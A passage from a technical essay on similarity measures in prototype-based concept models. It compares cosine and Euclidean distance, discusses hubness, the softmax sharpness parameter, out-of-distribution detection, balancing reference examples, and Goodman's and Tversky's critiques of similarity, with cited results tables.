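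Scaling the embeddings to length 1, which ranks neighbours the same way as cosine, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Averaged over these cases and one audio dataset, the figure for the most frequent 1% fell from 8.8 to 6.0, and the share of antihubs fell from 20% to 12%. Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) proved in *Hubs and Hyperspheres* that embeddings spread perfectly evenly over the sphere of directions would have no hubs. But an even spread would also separate objects that should be close together, so an encoder can't be trained for evenness alone.

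Trosten and colleagues also tested centring on the task of classifying new images from one labelled example per class, which is close to what a model with very few prototypes does. The table shows their results for embeddings scaled to length 1, with and without centring them first, averaged over six classifiers. Skewness measures how unevenly the images appear in one another's lists of neighbours, so a higher value means stronger hubs.

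| Encoder and dataset | Accuracy (%), not centred | Accuracy (%), centred | Skewness, not centred | Skewness, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, mini-ImageNet | 68.2 | 69.6 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18, tiered-ImageNet | 75.9 | 77.0 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18, birds | 78.1 | 78.3 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| WideRes28-10, mini-ImageNet | 74.3 | 71.3 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| WideRes28-10, tiered-ImageNet | 76.2 | 75.2 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
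| WideRes28-10, birds | 88.6 | 88.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Centring weakened the hubs and raised accuracy for one encoder, and did the reverse for the other. This supports the idea that hubs harm accuracy, but it also means that a developer can't assume centring will help and has to test it on held-out data.

A different approach accounts for how crowded each part of the space is, because the same cosine may indicate different degrees of similarity in different regions. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between embeddings from the language model BERT understated the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements. They suspect that frequent and rare words occupy regions with different geometry.

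Local scaling corrects for such differences by dividing the distance between two points by √(μ_i μ_j), where μ_i is the average distance from point i to its nearest neighbours. A hub has many close neighbours, so its μ is small and the division moves it further from other points. Salvy and colleagues repeated this step until all the averages were equal, which reduced the figure for the most frequent 1% to 1.7 and the share of antihubs to about zero. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) likewise describes scaling methods as more effective than centring for matching images with text.

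A prototype-based model could use this method by storing one correction factor for each prototype. The input's own factor would multiply all its distances equally, so it isn't needed to find the nearest prototypes. These studies did not test the effect on concept scores.

### The case for cosine

Despite these problems, cosine similarity has done better than Euclidean distance in most direct comparisons between prototype models. The main evidence is indirect, because it comes from ProtoPNet and its relatives, which predict classes such as bird species rather than concepts. The original ProtoPNet turns the distance d between an image part and a prototype into the similarity log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when d is 0.

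In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replaced this formula with cosine similarity in ProtoPNet and four related designs. ProtoPNet is notoriously sensitive to its training settings, so they used an automatic search to choose the settings for each version. Their appendix also reports a version of ProtoPNet that keeps the logarithmic formula but first scales the embeddings to length 1. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of the ProtoPNet models that did best on separate validation images.

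| Dataset and encoder | Euclidean | Euclidean at length 1 | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Birds, VGG-19 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 73.4 |
| Dogs, DenseNet-161 | 81.5 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Dogs, VGG-19 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 75.2 |

Cosine similarity outperformed the original formula in all six cases, by 1.2 to 9.4 percentage points. In five of them it also needed 31% to 62% fewer prototypes, so a person has fewer pictures to inspect.

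Scaling vectors to length 1 accounts for much, but not all, of the gain. Distance and cosine rank prototypes identically at that length, so the remaining difference probably comes from how the two formulas affect training, or from chance in the search for settings. The logarithmic formula rises steeply near a perfect match. If ε is negligible, it gives 0.4 at a cosine of 0, 1.8 at 0.9 and 3.9 at 0.99.

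The larger differences came from the other designs. Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes consist of several movable parts, reached 83.9% on dogs with ResNet-50 and cosine similarity, but 10.4% with Euclidean distance. The smallest difference was for TesNet on birds with ResNet-50, which reached 86.3% with Euclidean distance and 86.2% with cosine similarity.

Moffett and colleagues varied the learning rate and the embedding size, then compared how close prototypes were to parts of images from their own class and from other classes. The ratio of own-class to other-class similarity stayed close to 1 for cosine in all settings. For Euclidean distance it was often between 0.5 and 0.7, which means those prototypes were closer to the wrong classes.

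The comparison favours cosine partly because computing time was limited. Training passes were about a tenth as long as in the original ProtoPNet, and according to the appendix, the longer schedule probably helped the Euclidean version reach reasonable accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence that cosine is easier to train than that it would be more accurate after unlimited tuning. ProtoPNet with cosine is also not the best model on every dataset. On photographs of cars, the tuned version with DenseNet-161 reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with a published 92.7% for a more elaborate design. That gap is uncertain because the original dataset is no longer available and the replacement copy contains labelling errors.

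### HyperPG and a learned spread

A second comparison, from a 2026 workshop, points the same way. Li, Rudolf and colleagues, in *HyperPG*, tested Euclidean and cosine prototypes alongside a new kind that learns how far its influence should reach. A HyperPG prototype consists of a direction α, a preferred cosine μ and a spread σ. Its similarity to an embedding z is

s(z) = N(cos(z, α); μ, σ) / (G(1; μ, σ) − G(−1; μ, σ))

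where N is the height of a bell curve with its centre at μ and width σ, and G is the area under that curve to the left of a given value. The division is needed because cosines can't lie outside the range from −1 to 1.

With μ = 1, the similarity is highest for inputs that point in the direction α. At a cosine of 0.8, it falls to 14% of its maximum if σ is 0.1, but only to 80% if σ is 0.3. A prototype for a varied group can therefore match a wider range of inputs than other prototypes do. In the concept formula described earlier, however, all prototypes share the same β.

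Li and colleagues trained the models on the bird photographs, first with ProtoPNet's training procedure and then with a much simpler one. ViT is a transformer-based image encoder. The ordinary networks in the table have no prototypes. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training and encoder | Ordinary network | Euclidean | Cosine | HyperPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
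| Elaborate, ResNet-50 | 79.2 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Elaborate, DenseNet-121 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple, ResNet-50 | 79.2 | 61.4 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Simple, DenseNet-121 | 75.5 | 57.8 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| Simple, ViT | 78.5 | 23.4 | 69.2 | 72.9 |

Cosine was better than Euclidean distance in every row. It was also better than HyperPG after elaborate training, so HyperPG's learned spread helped only under the simpler training procedure. Cosine prototypes outperformed the ordinary network only on DenseNet-121 with elaborate training, although Li and colleagues write more generally that they outperform it.

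The large number of dimensions can't fully explain the weakness of Euclidean distance. Distances discriminate less well as dimensions are added, but so does cosine. Salvy and colleagues show that the cosine between two independent random vectors, with every coordinate drawn from a bell curve, approaches 0 as the number of dimensions grows. Experiments by Moffett and colleagues suggest that differences in vector length are a larger part of the problem.

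HyperPG can also learn a preferred cosine below 1. With μ = 0.5, the best matches form a ring at 60 degrees from α, and an input that points along α is a poor match. One prototype can then cover a region that would otherwise take many, but it is harder to inspect. The training image closest to α would not be typical of what the prototype responds to, and two images on opposite sides of the ring could match it equally well without resembling each other.

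## How similarities become weights, and what happens with unfamiliar inputs

The sharpness β determines how unevenly the softmax divides the weight among the prototypes. At β = 0 all m prototypes get the same weight, 1/m, so the concept score is the average of the labels. If half of the prototypes are round, every input scores 0.5 for "round". As β grows, the weight moves to the most similar prototype, and the score approaches that prototype's label.

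Between these extremes, the choice of β can change the answer. In an earlier example, an input had a cosine of 0.9 with one round prototype and 0.8 with each of three that were not round. Its score for "round" is 0.25 at β = 0, 0.48 at β = 10 and 0.80 at β = 25, and it passes 0.5 when β is about 11. With a high β, a single prototype can determine the score, even if its label is wrong.

A high β also magnifies the effect of small changes in the embedding on the score. Suppose an input is equally similar to one round prototype and one that is not round, and a change in lighting raises its cosine similarity to the round one by 0.02. The score rises from 0.5 to 0.505 at β = 1, to 0.62 at β = 25 and to 0.88 at β = 100.

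### How large β has to be

Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, a small β limits how much weight any prototype can get. The best case for a prototype is a cosine of 1 with the input while all the others have a cosine of −1. Its weight is then

exp(β) / (exp(β) + (m − 1) exp(−β)) = 1 / (1 + (m − 1) exp(−2β))

At β = 1, a single prototype's weight can be at most 71% with four prototypes and about 2% with 350. Similarly, if a share r of the prototypes have a concept, the concept's score cannot exceed 1 / (1 + ((1 − r) / r) exp(−2β)).

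The table gives both limits for 350 prototypes, 35 of which have the concept. The last column shows how much the closest prototype's cosine must exceed every other prototype's for that prototype to get 90% of the weight.

| β | Largest possible weight | Largest possible concept score | Lead needed for 90% of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.3% | 0.11 | impossible |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.45 | impossible |
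| 5 | 98.4% | above 0.999 | 1.61 |
| 10 | above 99.9% | above 0.999 | 0.81 |
| 25 | above 99.9% | above 0.999 | 0.32 |

These limits support the earlier reading of the "temperature of 25" in Colamonaco and colleagues' bird model as a multiplier. If 25 divided the cosines instead, β would be 0.04, and a concept labelled 1 in a tenth of the model's 350 prototypes could never score above 0.11. The model would always predict that the concept was absent, so its balanced accuracy for that concept, which averages the accuracy on images with and without it, would be 50%. The bird model reached 90.0% on its concepts.

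Research on face recognition had already found that the multiplier must be above a minimum value. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) reports that training does not converge when the multiplier is very low. It derives a minimum from the number of classes, assuming that the class centres are at least 90 degrees apart. *CosFace* (2018) derives one from the number of classes and the probability that the classifier should assign to a class at its centre. With 350 prototypes at right angles to one another, the multiplier β must be at least 8.05 for an input that exactly matches one prototype to give that prototype 90% of the weight.

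The multiplier β can become too large if the network learns it. In the 2017 experiments, training increased β to fit easy examples more closely, but a lower, fixed value gave better results. This suggests choosing the β that performs best on held-out data.

### When the weights are true probabilities

The weights have an exact probabilistic meaning under a simple model of how embeddings arise. Suppose each input comes from one of the m prototypes, and each prototype has the same chance, 1/m, of being its source. The scaled embedding ẑ then follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on the sphere of vectors of length 1. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, a paper on detecting unfamiliar medical images, give its density, which in the present notation is

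p(ẑ | j) = C_d(κ) exp(κ s_j)

The concentration κ determines how tightly the embeddings cluster around the prototype, and κ = 0 spreads them evenly over the sphere. The constant C_d(κ) makes the total probability 1 and depends only on κ and the number of dimensions d. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the input came from prototype j:

P(j | ẑ) = (1/m) C_d(κ) exp(κ s_j) / Σ_i (1/m) C_d(κ) exp(κ s_i)

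Both 1/m and C_d(κ) appear in every term, so they cancel:

P(j | ẑ) = exp(κ s_j) / Σ_i exp(κ s_i)

This is the prototype weight w_j with β = κ. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, derive the same result for classes with one centre each. The concept score is then also a probability, provided that the chance π_jk does not depend on where the embedding lies around the prototype.

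A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 90% of the inputs scoring 0.9 for "round" are round. Several of the assumptions behind the derivation can fail and make the scores miscalibrated.

If the prototypes have different spreads, C_d(κ) no longer cancels. For example, an input in three dimensions might have a cosine of 0.8 with a tight prototype (κ = 25) and 0.6 with a loose one (κ = 5). With a shared β of 10, the tight prototype gets 88% of the weight. Its correct probability is only 20%, because its inputs rarely fall that far from it. HyperPG avoids assuming equal spread by learning a separate spread for each prototype.

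Some prototypes may also be more likely sources of an input than others. If half of the prototypes are round but only 10% of the inputs are, a score of 0.67 for "round" should be about 0.18. To correct for unequal class frequencies, Burapacheep and Li multiply each exponential by the probability of its class.

The embeddings also may not form a single, even cluster around each prototype. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) models each class as a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions and lets the number of prototypes vary by class. According to the paper, a fixed number gives simple classes more prototypes than they need and complex classes too few.

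The β that gives the best predictions may be far from the κ that describes the embeddings. In 512 dimensions, a von Mises-Fisher distribution with κ = 25 is almost uniform, and its embeddings have an average cosine of about 0.05 with their centre. An average cosine of 0.9 requires a κ of about 2,400. Setting β to 2,400 would give the closest prototype nearly all the weight in almost every case. Such certainty would be justified only if embeddings scattered evenly in all directions around a prototype, but they often vary much more in some directions than in others.

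The derivation therefore explains the formula's form but doesn't guarantee that a particular score is calibrated. A developer who needs calibrated scores can compare them with the labels of held-out inputs and adjust β, though no single value of β can correct for different spreads.

### Why an unfamiliar input can get a confident score

The derivation also assumes that every input came from one of the prototypes. It leaves no probability for anything else, so the weights sum to 1 even when the input resembles none of them. As noted earlier, adding the same number a to every cosine changes no weight, because the factor exp(βa) cancels:

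exp(β(s_j + a)) / Σ_i exp(β(s_i + a)) = exp(βa) exp(βs_j) / (exp(βa) Σ_i exp(βs_i)) = w_j

Suppose a photograph of a spider's web has cosines of 0.12 with the apple, 0.10 with the ball, 0.02 with the fridge and 0.01 with the book. It is nearly at a right angle to all four (83 to 89 degrees), yet its score for "round" is 0.72 at β = 10 and 0.92 at β = 25. An object with cosines of 0.92, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.81 would get the same scores, although it closely resembles the stored examples. Raising β makes the scores of familiar inputs more decisive, but it also makes the web's score more extreme.

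The effect is weaker when there are many prototypes and the input is unrelated to all of them. For a random direction in 512 dimensions and 350 unrelated prototypes, the largest weight at β = 25 would typically be about 4%, and the concept scores would stay near the average labels. These scores can still mislead, because a concept that a tenth of the prototypes have would score about 0.1, which looks like good evidence that it is absent. A score near 0.5 for "round" is ambiguous, because the input may closely resemble both round and non-round prototypes, or neither.

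The softmax calculates a measure of familiarity, but dividing by the sum of the exponentials removes it. Burapacheep and Li recover it from that sum:

S = (1/β) log Σ_j exp(β s_j)

Adding the same amount to every cosine raises S by that amount. At β = 10, S is 0.93 for the orange and 0.21 for the web. When β is large, S is close to the highest cosine. Burapacheep and Li prove that, under the von Mises-Fisher model with equally likely classes, S equals 1/β times the logarithm of the embedding's probability density, plus a constant. A low S therefore means that the embedding has a low probability density under that model. Computing S adds one line to the code given earlier, `torch.logsumexp(beta * s, dim=0) / beta`.

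### A minimum-similarity threshold

The simplest remedy is to reject an input when S or the input's highest cosine falls below a threshold. With a minimum cosine of 0.5, the model would score the orange but not the web.

This approach is common in research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. *Don't Break the Boundary* (2026) describes setting a threshold on either the highest similarity or the negative free energy, which is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, as in S. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) uses a small set of labelled examples to build class prototypes from several layers of a trained network, and chooses the threshold on validation data. Neither method needs to change the class prediction for the inputs it accepts.

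*ProtoGCD* (2025) proposes using either an energy score or the largest class probability. The largest probability is a poor choice for the formula discussed here because the softmax removes the overall level of similarity. The web and the object whose cosines are 0.8 higher have the same largest weight, 0.57 at β = 25, so no threshold on that weight can separate them.

Burapacheep and Li tested S on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set each method's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured the percentage of unfamiliar images it also accepted, where lower is better. The "distant" column averages this percentage over three datasets, including one of textures, and the "similar" column gives it for NINCO, whose images are closer in meaning to the ImageNet classes.

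| Measure of familiarity | Embeddings trained at length 1 | Distant images accepted | Similar images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest class probability | No | 51.5 | 56.9 |
| Energy score | No | 38.4 | 60.6 |
| ASH, which prunes activations | No | 19.5 | 53.0 |
| Distance to nearest training images (KNN+) | Yes | 21.9 | 53.4 |
| S | Yes | 15.3 | 48.2 |

S did best in both columns, but it still accepted nearly half of the similar images. The methods also used differently trained networks, so the formula alone doesn't explain the gap between S and the energy score. The sharpness test is more specific to S. On a smaller image dataset, S worked best when β was roughly the same at test time as in training, as the theory predicts.

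When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the inputs that even a good detector rejects may be familiar. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 15% of unfamiliar ones. It would reject about 50 familiar inputs and 8 or 9 unfamiliar ones.

A component shared by all embeddings makes a fixed threshold less useful. If an encoder added a coordinate of 3 to embeddings of length 1, the web's highest cosine would rise from 0.12 to 0.91 and the orange's from 0.90 to 0.99. Both would then pass a threshold of 0.5, so the developer has to choose the threshold for each encoder, after any centring. No threshold can reliably screen out an unfamiliar object if the encoder places it right beside a prototype.

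Rare but legitimate inputs are another difficulty. Anudeep and Sundaresan point out that detectors often confuse rare diseases with unfamiliar images. Their system combines three classifiers, which specialise in different parts of the range from common to rare classes, with a separate detector trained on images from outside the medical datasets. They report that it reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted, compared with the best earlier methods, by 8.45% on retinal images, 13.02% on skin images and 36.90% on tissue slides. The classifiers use a more flexible formula than scaled cosines, so these results don't show how well a simple threshold would work.

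All of these methods predict classes rather than named concepts. A threshold on the input's similarity to the prototypes can be added to a concept model without retraining, but its error rates would have to be measured again. HyperPG has no such results either. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) mentions outlier detection only as a possible future use of probabilistic prototypes.

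### A "none of these" prototype

A developer can also add an extra option to the softmax, with a fixed similarity s_0 to every input. Its weight is

w_0 = exp(β s_0) / (exp(β s_0) + Σ_j exp(β s_j))

With s_0 = 0.5 and β = 10, "none of these" gets 95% of the weight for the web and 1% for the orange. Unlike a threshold, this option reduces the other weights gradually as the input becomes less familiar. The model needs to report the "none of these" weight, w_0, separately. If it instead gives "none of these" a label of 0 for every concept, the web scores 0.04 for "round", and a person could take this as evidence that the web isn't round.

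Probability theory suggests a value for s_0, but it is too low to be practical. The "none of these" option corresponds to a uniform distribution over the sphere, which is a von Mises-Fisher distribution with κ = 0. If this option has the same prior probability as each of the four prototypes, then s_0 is about 0.02 in 512 dimensions with β = 25. "None of these" would then get only 5% of the weight for the web, because a distribution with κ = 25 is so spread out in 512 dimensions that a cosine of 0.12 counts as a good match. Like a threshold, s_0 has to be set using held-out data.

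Training can also produce a prototype of this kind. Colamonaco and colleagues show examples from CLEVR-Hans3 in which their model selects an empty, black prototype when part of the image contains no object. This handles missing objects, but an unfamiliar object would not look black and could still match an ordinary prototype.

A single learned prototype is unlikely to cover all unfamiliar inputs, because they can lie in many different directions. Anudeep and Sundaresan describe earlier classifiers that reserve one or more classes for outliers and learn them from additional images. These methods rely on those images being similar enough to what the model later encounters. A fixed s_0 avoids this problem, but it still depends on the encoder to keep unfamiliar inputs away from the prototypes.

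### Separate scores in PIP-Net

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, take a different approach, in which the final scores need not sum to 1. Their image classifier, from 2023, can give a low score to every class. It reaches its decision in four steps:

1. A neural network divides the image into a grid of patches.
2. At each patch, a softmax divides a weight of 1 among the prototypes.
3. The highest weight that a prototype gets at any patch becomes its presence score, between 0 and 1.
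4. Each class has a weight of zero or more for every prototype, and its score is the sum of the presence scores multiplied by these weights.

If none of the prototypes that matter to a class are present, the score for that class is close to zero. If all the classes score close to zero, the model abstains. It can also give high scores to two classes when an image contains both.

The softmax in step 2 still assigns every patch to some mixture of prototypes, so PIP-Net hasn't fully removed the forced choice. It can abstain partly because most class weights are exactly zero. In the version trained on cats and dogs with the ConvNeXt network, only about 172 of the 768 prototypes counted towards any class. A patch of a car could match one of the other 596 without adding to any class's score, so those prototypes probably act as a "none of these" option.

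Training has to preserve the meaning of a zero score. Nauta and colleagues apply a softmax to the class scores only during training. Before that softmax, they replace each class score o with log(o² + 1), which keeps zero at zero and discourages very large scores. They decided against scaling the presence scores to a fixed length because it could greatly increase scores close to zero. It would also make each prototype's score depend on the others.

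Nauta and colleagues tested detection of unfamiliar images by training a model on one dataset and presenting it with images from another. They set a threshold for each class so that the model accepted 95% of familiar images. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images it accepted.

| Training images | Cats and dogs | Birds | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cats and dogs | – | 12.9 | 0.9 |
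| Birds | 8.1 | – | 1.1 |
| Cars | 5.6 | 7.8 | – |

These error rates are low, but a car is easy to tell from a bird. A bird species missing from the training data would be a harder test, and S's results on similar images suggest that the error rate would rise considerably. The experiment also didn't compare PIP-Net with other detectors on the same images.

A concept model could borrow the idea by scoring the evidence for and against a concept separately. For example, it could score the evidence for "round" by taking the input's highest cosine similarity with any round prototype, subtracting a threshold of 0.5, multiplying by 10 and applying the sigmoid function. It would score the evidence against "round" in the same way, using the prototypes that are not round.

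| Input | Evidence for "round" | Evidence for "not round" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orange (cosines 0.9 and 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Spider's web (0.12 and 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Object similar to both (0.9 and 0.9) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Two low scores indicate an unfamiliar input, and two high scores indicate conflicting evidence. The ordinary formula gives 0.5 for the conflicting evidence and 0.73 for the web, using the same two cosines and β = 10. However, the model no longer follows the simple rule that each prototype contributes its weight times its label, and the developer has to choose another threshold. PIP-Net's results are for class scores, so they support the general approach but not this formula.

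## Choosing and labelling the reference examples

Positive examples determine which forms of a concept the model can recognise, but the model also needs negative examples, such as the fridge and the book in Barbiero's illustration, to determine where the concept stops. If every prototype is round, every input, even a cereal box, scores 1 for "round", because the weights sum to 1 and every label is 1.

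The most useful negative examples are close to that boundary. Suppose an egg has cosines of 0.8 with the apple, 0.7 with the ball, 0.3 with the fridge and 0.2 with the book. At β = 10 it scores 0.99 for "round". A developer who doesn't count eggs as round could add a rugby ball labelled "not round". If the egg has a cosine of 0.9 with the rugby ball, its score falls to 0.33. An orange with a cosine of 0.6 with the rugby ball still scores 0.96. Adding a second fridge instead would lower the egg's score by less than 0.01.

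Each prototype also needs a label for every concept, and a missing label is not the same as a 0. If nobody had labelled the ball for "round" and the software stored a 0, the orange's score at β = 1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.35. Leaving the ball out of the calculation for "round" would give 0.51. Borderline objects, such as the egg, can also have a label between 0 and 1.

### Variety and number

Adding copies of a round example raises every input's score for "round", whereas adding a new kind of example changes the scores of the inputs that resemble it. Suppose a lorry wheel and an oven both have cosines of 0.3 with the apple, 0.3 with the ball, 0.5 with the fridge and 0.2 with the book. Both score 0.20 for "round" at β = 10. Ten more apples with the same embedding as the first would raise both scores to 0.61, so the model would call the oven round too. Adding a single tractor tyre instead,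 with a cosine of 0.9 with the wheel and 0.4 with the oven, would raise the wheel's score to 0.98 and the oven's to only 0.38.

Variety in irrelevant properties helps people inspecting the prototypes. In the model of handwritten digits that Colamonaco and colleagues trained, the prototypes for "3" differ in colour and position. In their face model, the prototypes for "brown hair" have different hairstyles, and they conclude that hairstyle doesn't matter for predicting brown hair. The pictures make this plausible but don't prove it, because the encoder could still match a curly-haired face mainly with curly-haired prototypes.

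Colamonaco and colleagues found that accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, rose with the number of prototypes. They explain that a small set may not represent the full variety of the data, but a larger set takes more effort to inspect. Their digit model has 30 prototypes, the same as the number of combinations of ten digits and three colours. The CLEVR-Hans3 experiment varied only the number of prototypes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a smaller but more varied set could have achieved.

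### Unequal numbers

Even exact copies affect the score. In the main example at β = 1, the exponentials of the apple and the ball add up to 4.685, and those of the fridge and the book to 2.327. Three extra copies of the fridge add 3 × 1.221 to the second total, so the orange's score for "round" falls from 0.67 to

4.685 / (4.685 + 2.327 + 3.664) = 0.44

The orange is now "not round", although neither it nor the variety of the examples has changed. At β = 10, the same copies lower the score only from 0.999 to 0.997 because the fridge has little weight. A high β doesn't solve the problem when the surplus examples are close to the input, as in the earlier case of one close round prototype and three slightly less similar ones.

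A developer can balance the set by removing duplicates or choosing equal numbers of positive and negative examples, or can replace each group with its average. Averaging four identical fridges gives the original fridge, so the score returns to 0.67. Averaging works badly for the pea and the lorry wheel described earlier, because the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine with any other vector is undefined. A safer version averages only similar examples, with one average for peas and another for wheels.

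Weighting keeps all the examples. The model divides each exponential by the number of prototypes in its group, so the score becomes

c = (Σ₊ exp(β s_j) / n₊) / (Σ₊ exp(β s_j) / n₊ + Σ₋ exp(β s_j) / n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative prototypes. With two positive and five negative prototypes, including the four fridges, the orange scores 0.66 at β = 1, almost the same as before the duplication.

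However, equal weighting amounts to assuming that half of all inputs have the concept, so a rare concept still needs the correction for unequal frequencies described earlier.

One set of weights can't balance every concept when the concepts share prototypes. "Edible" has one positive example, the apple, and three negative ones, so the apple would need three times the weight of each other prototype. That would unbalance "round" by giving the round prototypes twice the total weight of the others. Using separate weights for each concept avoids this conflict. Balancing "edible" on its own raises the orange's score at β = 1 from 0.35 to 0.62. The drawback is that a single weight no longer explains all of a prototype's contributions.

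Many concepts are absent from most training images, so a network can keep its average error low by predicting that they are absent. Colamonaco and colleagues compensate by weighting errors on positive labels according to how often each concept occurs. This weighting affects what the network learns, but it doesn't correct a surplus of negative prototypes in the finished set.

### Alike in one respect but not in another

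Even with a balanced set, the model can be wrong when an input resembles a prototype in a way unrelated to the concept. Suppose a banana has cosines of 0.7 with the apple, 0.2 with the ball, 0.1 with the fridge and 0.3 with the book. At β = 10, the apple gets 97% of the weight, so the banana correctly scores 0.97 for "edible" but also scores 0.98 for "round". Lowering β to 1 doesn't help, because the scores become 0.35 and 0.57 and the model gets both concepts wrong.

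All the labels in this example are correct. The model makes the mistake because it uses the same cosine of 0.7 for both concepts, even though the banana resembles the apple as a food but not in shape.

Nelson Goodman's *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), a French translation of a 1970 philosophy essay, argues that calling two things similar means little until someone specifies in what respect. Any two things share some property. Counting shared properties doesn't help if every group that contains both things counts as a property. In a world with only an apple, a ball and a fridge, the apple and the ball share two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three, but so do the apple and the fridge. Similarity depends on which properties are important, and that depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's airport example, a passer-by may notice a suitcase's shape and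 colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination.

Goodman also pointed out that calling two things "similar in being round" only means that both are round. This is a serious objection to the idea that comparison explains how a model recognises a concept. If an encoder produces embeddings that are close only when two objects are both round, most of the processing that detects roundness happens in the encoder, before the embeddings are compared.

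The members of a group can all resemble one another without sharing a common property. Goodman imagined three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, high cosine similarity between every pair of a concept's positive prototypes doesn't show that they all share the property the concept is named after.

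Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, a paper in psychology, proposed a formula that makes the choice of properties explicit. It treats an object a as a set of features A, and an object b as a set B:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − γ f(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. For a banana and an apple, "edible" is a common feature, while "round" belongs only to the apple. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and γ are weights of zero or more (γ replaces Tversky's β, which has another meaning here). The prominence of features and the three weights can change with the task. A shared cosine can't adapt in this way, because the encoder fixes the importance of each property regardless of which concept is being scored.

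Tversky also questioned whether distances in a single space can represent human judgements. In his example, based on William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics at the time, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Cosines cannot fully reproduce this pattern. If an apple has a cosine of 0.9 with a ball because both are round, and 0.9 with a banana because both are fruit, the angles are about 26 degrees each. The ball and the banana can then be at most 52 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.62. Tversky added that such examples do not necessarily refute the distance model.

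His other main objection was that similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. People judge an ellipse to be more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse, but cosine similarity is the same in both directions. This matters less for a prototype-based model, which always compares in the same direction, from the input to the stored examples.

### Shape and colour in Matching Networks

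Developmental psychologists had already designed experiments to find out the respect in which people compare objects. When children learn a new word for an object, they tend to apply it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted these experiments to Matching Networks, the image classifiers whose softmax over cosines resembles the concept formula.

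Each test used three photographs. The probe was the object to classify, the shape match had the same shape in a different colour, and the colour match had the same colour in a different shape. The probe might be a silver tuning fork, the shape match a black tuning fork and the colour match a silver guitar capo. The network received the two matches as its only labelled examples and had to give the probe one of their labels. The shape bias is the share of probes that got the label of the shape match, so 0.5 means no preference.

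The first set, from a psychology laboratory, had ten triples of objects, each on five backgrounds. Ritter and colleagues collected a second set of 30 triples from the web, all on white backgrounds, in about two days. They tested a Matching Network and a simpler baseline that chose the nearest example. Both used embeddings from Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The last row of the table gives the mean and standard deviation for 15 Inception networks that differed only in their random starting values.

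| Model | Shape bias, laboratory photographs | Shape bias, web photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching Network | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Inception with nearest example | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 15 Inception networks | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |

The preference for shape would be a serious problem for a colour concept. If the black tuning fork were labelled "not silver" and the capo "silver", the baseline would call the silver tuning fork "not silver". It would make this kind of mistake on 29 of the 30 web triples, even if every label were correct.

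The 15 networks had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, and their accuracy had no clear relation to their shape bias (the correlation was 0.15 on the laboratory photographs and −0.06 on the web photographs). A developer therefore can't use an encoder's accuracy to judge how strongly it favours shape. Ritter and colleagues describe the variation between networks as large, although a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to only two or three of the 50 laboratory triples. A single network's shape bias also fluctuated by up to three standard deviations during training.

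Across 45 Matching Networks, the shape bias closely followed that of the Inception network that supplied the embeddings, and the bias stayed constant while the Matching Network trained. This suggests that the preference came from the encoder rather than the comparison. Ritter and colleagues kept the encoder fixed during this training, so the result doesn't show whether training the encoder on concept labels would change the preference. The triples also compare shape only with colour, so they don't test how much texture matters.

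### Separate comparisons for each concept

One remedy is to let the model compare embeddings differently for each concept. In *Conditional Similarity Networks*, Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos (2016) observe that a red triangle should be close to a red circle when the model compares colours, and close to a blue triangle when it compares shapes. Their network produces one embedding and learns a mask for each kind of similarity. A mask is a list of non-negative numbers that multiply the embedding's coordinates before the comparison. This deliberately uses the coordinate scaling that can otherwise distort cosines.

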